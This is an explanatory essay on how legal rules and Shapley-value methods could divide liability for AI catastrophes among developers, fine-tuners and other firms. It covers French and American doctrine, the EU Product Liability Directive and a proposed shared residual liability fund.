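Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the victims lose what C can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the victims may collect the full sum from any of the companies. If they choose A, it pays $100 million and then claims contributions from the others, recovering $30 million from B and nothing from C. Some legal systems divide C's unpaid $20 million between A and B in proportion to their shares. Joint and several liability thus lets the victims collect before the companies argue about their shares.

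Under the French version of this rule, the companies may have little guidance in that argument. Bruno Deffains explains the rule in an introduction to a reprint of Ferey and Dehez (2016), *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*. If any of the companies was at fault, they contribute according to the seriousness of each one's conduct and its causal role. If none was at fault, only the causal role counts, with equal shares as the fallback. French law gives no formula for combining seriousness with causal role.

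Market-share liability applies when nobody can identify the company that caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff had developed tumours that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she could not find out which had supplied her mother. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would be liable for a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the drug her mother took.

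In any single case, this rule almost certainly makes companies pay the wrong amounts. If two companies each had half the market, each pays 50% of the damages, although the guilty one should pay everything and the innocent one nothing. Over many cases the errors cancel out. A company with 30% of the market probably caused about 300 of 1,000 injuries, and it pays 30% of the damages in all 1,000.

Market-share liability suits AI catastrophes poorly because they would be too rare for errors in individual cases to cancel out. Market share also measures a company's contribution to the risk only if the products are equally dangerous, as identical pills are. A model with weak safeguards might have 1% of users but attract half of the attackers. The rule is better suited to frequent, smaller harms such as AI-written fraud, if courts can correct market shares for differences in safety.

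### When legal shares match the Shapley value

Ferey and Dehez argue that the Shapley value describes how American courts are supposed to divide damages when one wrongdoer makes another's damage worse. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, proposes that courts first separate the damage by cause, then divide what several parties caused together according to their responsibility. Ferey and Dehez show that this procedure corresponds to a Shapley value weighted by each party's responsibility.

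Suppose a careless driver injures a pedestrian and does $40,000 of damage, and a careless surgeon then raises the total to $100,000. The surgeon would have done no damage without the accident, so the extra $60,000 is all interaction term.

| | Driver | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: damage with one cause | 40,000 | 0 |
| Step 2: joint damage, if the surgeon is twice as responsible | 20,000 | 40,000 |
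| Total, the weighted Shapley value | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Shapley value with equal weights | 70,000 | 30,000 |

In an earlier paper, *How to Share Joint Liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. In this example, an acceptable judgment must make the driver pay at least $40,000, the damage the accident would have done without the surgeon, and the surgeon at most $60,000. This is the reversed no-undercut condition that suits complementary risk. Dehez and Ferey show that weighted Shapley values are always acceptable, and that every acceptable judgment implies a set of weights. If a court made the driver pay $75,000, the driver would bear $35,000 of the joint $60,000 and the surgeon $25,000, so the implied weights would be 7 to 5.

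Any payment by the driver between $40,000 and $100,000 matches some weighted Shapley value, so a court can use this result to rule out payments outside that range but not to choose the weights.

The match also fails when each wrongdoer alone would have caused all the damage. If either of two fires would have destroyed a $100,000 house, requiring each person who set one to pay at least the damage it would have caused alone would raise at least $200,000. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, still recommend the Shapley value, which assigns each person $50,000. That amount could serve as a benchmark when one of them has paid the victim in full and claims a contribution from the other.

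In a single plaintiff's case, market-share liability does not follow the Shapley value. A manufacturer that did not make the pill that harmed the plaintiff added nothing to the injury, so its Shapley value is 0, but it still pays.

Ferey and Dehez focus mainly on fairness after the damage has happened. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) examines what the rules encourage beforehand and finds that but-for causation can leave everyone careless. Suppose two developers could each take precautions for $10 million, and a loss of $100 million occurs if either fails to. If both are careless, neither is a but-for cause, so neither pays or has a reason to change. If liability follows the Shapley value instead, each owes $50 million, which it could avoid by spending $10 million on precautions. The paper finds that both the NESS test and the Shapley value give the best incentives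 when the parties act at the same time, and it favors the Shapley value. Companies in an AI supply chain mostly act one after another, so this finding applies better to rival developers.

### AI liability in Europe and the United States

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people don't have to prove negligence, but they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. They can claim against the manufacturer and, if the defect was in a component, also against the component's manufacturer, who could be the provider of a base model.

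If several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. It does not set their shares, but a company that has paid can claim from the others under national law. Contracts may also affect the final division. For example, a company that uses a small supplier's software as a component can agree not to claim money back from that supplier. A third party's contribution to the damage, such as an attacker's, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victims. In the earlier example, where attackers were a fourth actor with 3.08 of the 10 units of risk, the companies would in practice have to cover the attackers' share too.

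A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer. Where safety rules set no threshold for substantial modification, the test includes whether the change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. A fine-tuner that removed a model's safeguards could meet this test while using far too little computing power to reach the one-third compute threshold in the guidelines to the AI Act.

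The directive also lets courts presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. For AI, many of those rules are not yet in force. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The directive also covers only some of the losses from a catastrophe. People can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but a company whose factory stood idle during a blackout cannot claim under it.

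In the United States, the division of damages depends mainly on state law. Some states keep full joint and several liability, some have abolished it, and others apply it only to defendants above a certain percentage of fault. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue the developers of defective AI systems under federal law. It would extend liability to deployers that substantially modify a system or deliberately misuse it.

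### Sharing the part that one company cannot pay

All these rules assume that somebody can pay for the harm. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) notes that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could cover. A company has little financial reason to prevent losses that exceed its assets, and victims are not compensated for the excess.

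Friedman proposes that the other frontier AI companies pay whatever damages the responsible company cannot. The proposal follows the American system of guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the claims of an insurer that has failed. Each company's contribution would be proportional to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the number of parameters in its models, and its revenue from AI. Suppose a catastrophe costs $1 trillion and the responsible company can pay $200 billion. If three other companies have riskiness scores of 5, 3 and 2, they would owe $400 billion, $240 billion and $160 billion of the remaining $800 billion.

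The scheme is meant partly to compensate victims and partly to give companies a reason to watch one another. Friedman expects them to agree on common safety practices and audits, form mutual insurers, and share tools for controlling AI systems. A company currently gains little from giving such tools away, but under the scheme it would lower its own exposure by making its rivals safer.

An obvious objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when others bear part of the cost. Friedman replies that the other companies would normally pay only after the responsible company had exhausted its own means, so it would have as much to lose as it does now. He allows exceptions, such as when the company is close to a major safety breakthrough and its collapse would make everyone less safe. In those cases, the money could be a loan. He also argues that moral hazard already exists, because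 the public bears whatever a bankrupt company can't pay. Moving that cost to other AI companies at least places it with people who understand the risk and have a reason to object.

This answers the claim that the scheme would make companies more reckless than they are today. Whether it would make them more careful depends on whether rivals can see and influence what a reckless company does. Companies already find it hard to judge how strong one another's safeguards are. They would also have little influence over developers in other countries, who might not belong to the scheme. And if underlying liability law seldom held the first company responsible, as Friedman acknowledges, the others would have little to fear.

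### Do the proxies measure contribution to risk?

Computing power, parameters and revenue, the proxies Friedman uses, measure a company's size. Of the three methods, Euler allocation is the most similar to these proxies because it also starts from an actor's scale. However, it includes the rate at which risk rises with that scale, which the proxies leave out. The proxies would give the right shares if each unit of computing power added the same amount of risk at every company and the risks didn't interact. In that case, leave-one-out attribution and Shapley values would give the same shares too.

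Safeguards are the main reason the rate differs. Suppose two developers are equally large, but one has a risk of 6 in 10,000 per year and the other, thanks to better safeguards, has a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the risks are independent, all three methods assign them about 6 and 1, while under a formula based on size they would owe the same amount. The first developer could lower its charge by shrinking but not by copying the second one's safeguards. Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, so the formula would need some direct measure of safety, such as audit results.

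The individual proxies have other gaps. A company that gives away its model's weights earns no revenue from people who run copies, although those copies can be the hardest to control. Parameter count would count the same parameters for both a base provider and a fine-tuner, as with Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2. None of the three proxies accounts for substitution, so two companies with interchangeable models would be assigned the same combined risk as two companies whose risks add up.

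These are weaknesses in a measure of contribution, but the payments in Friedman's scheme resemble insurance premiums more than damages. The companies that cover the excess may have had no part in the catastrophe, and so have a degree of responsibility of 0. Size is also easy to check and roughly tracks the ability to pay, and these advantages may matter as much as accuracy for a fund that has to collect hundreds of billions of dollars.

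Contributions could also be based on expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on their responsibility for addressing each of 24 risks. Governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. People affected by AI mostly received medians of 2 or 3, and the experts also gave relatively low ratings to the companies that supply computing power and data.

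The ratings show who the experts think should act, but they do not divide responsibility into shares. Each rating combines an actor's duty to act, ability to act and causal influence, and several actors can score 5 for the same risk. Rescaling two such scores to total 100% would give each actor 50%. Adding a third actor with a score of 5 would cut each share to 33%, even though the experts' ratings of the first two had not changed.
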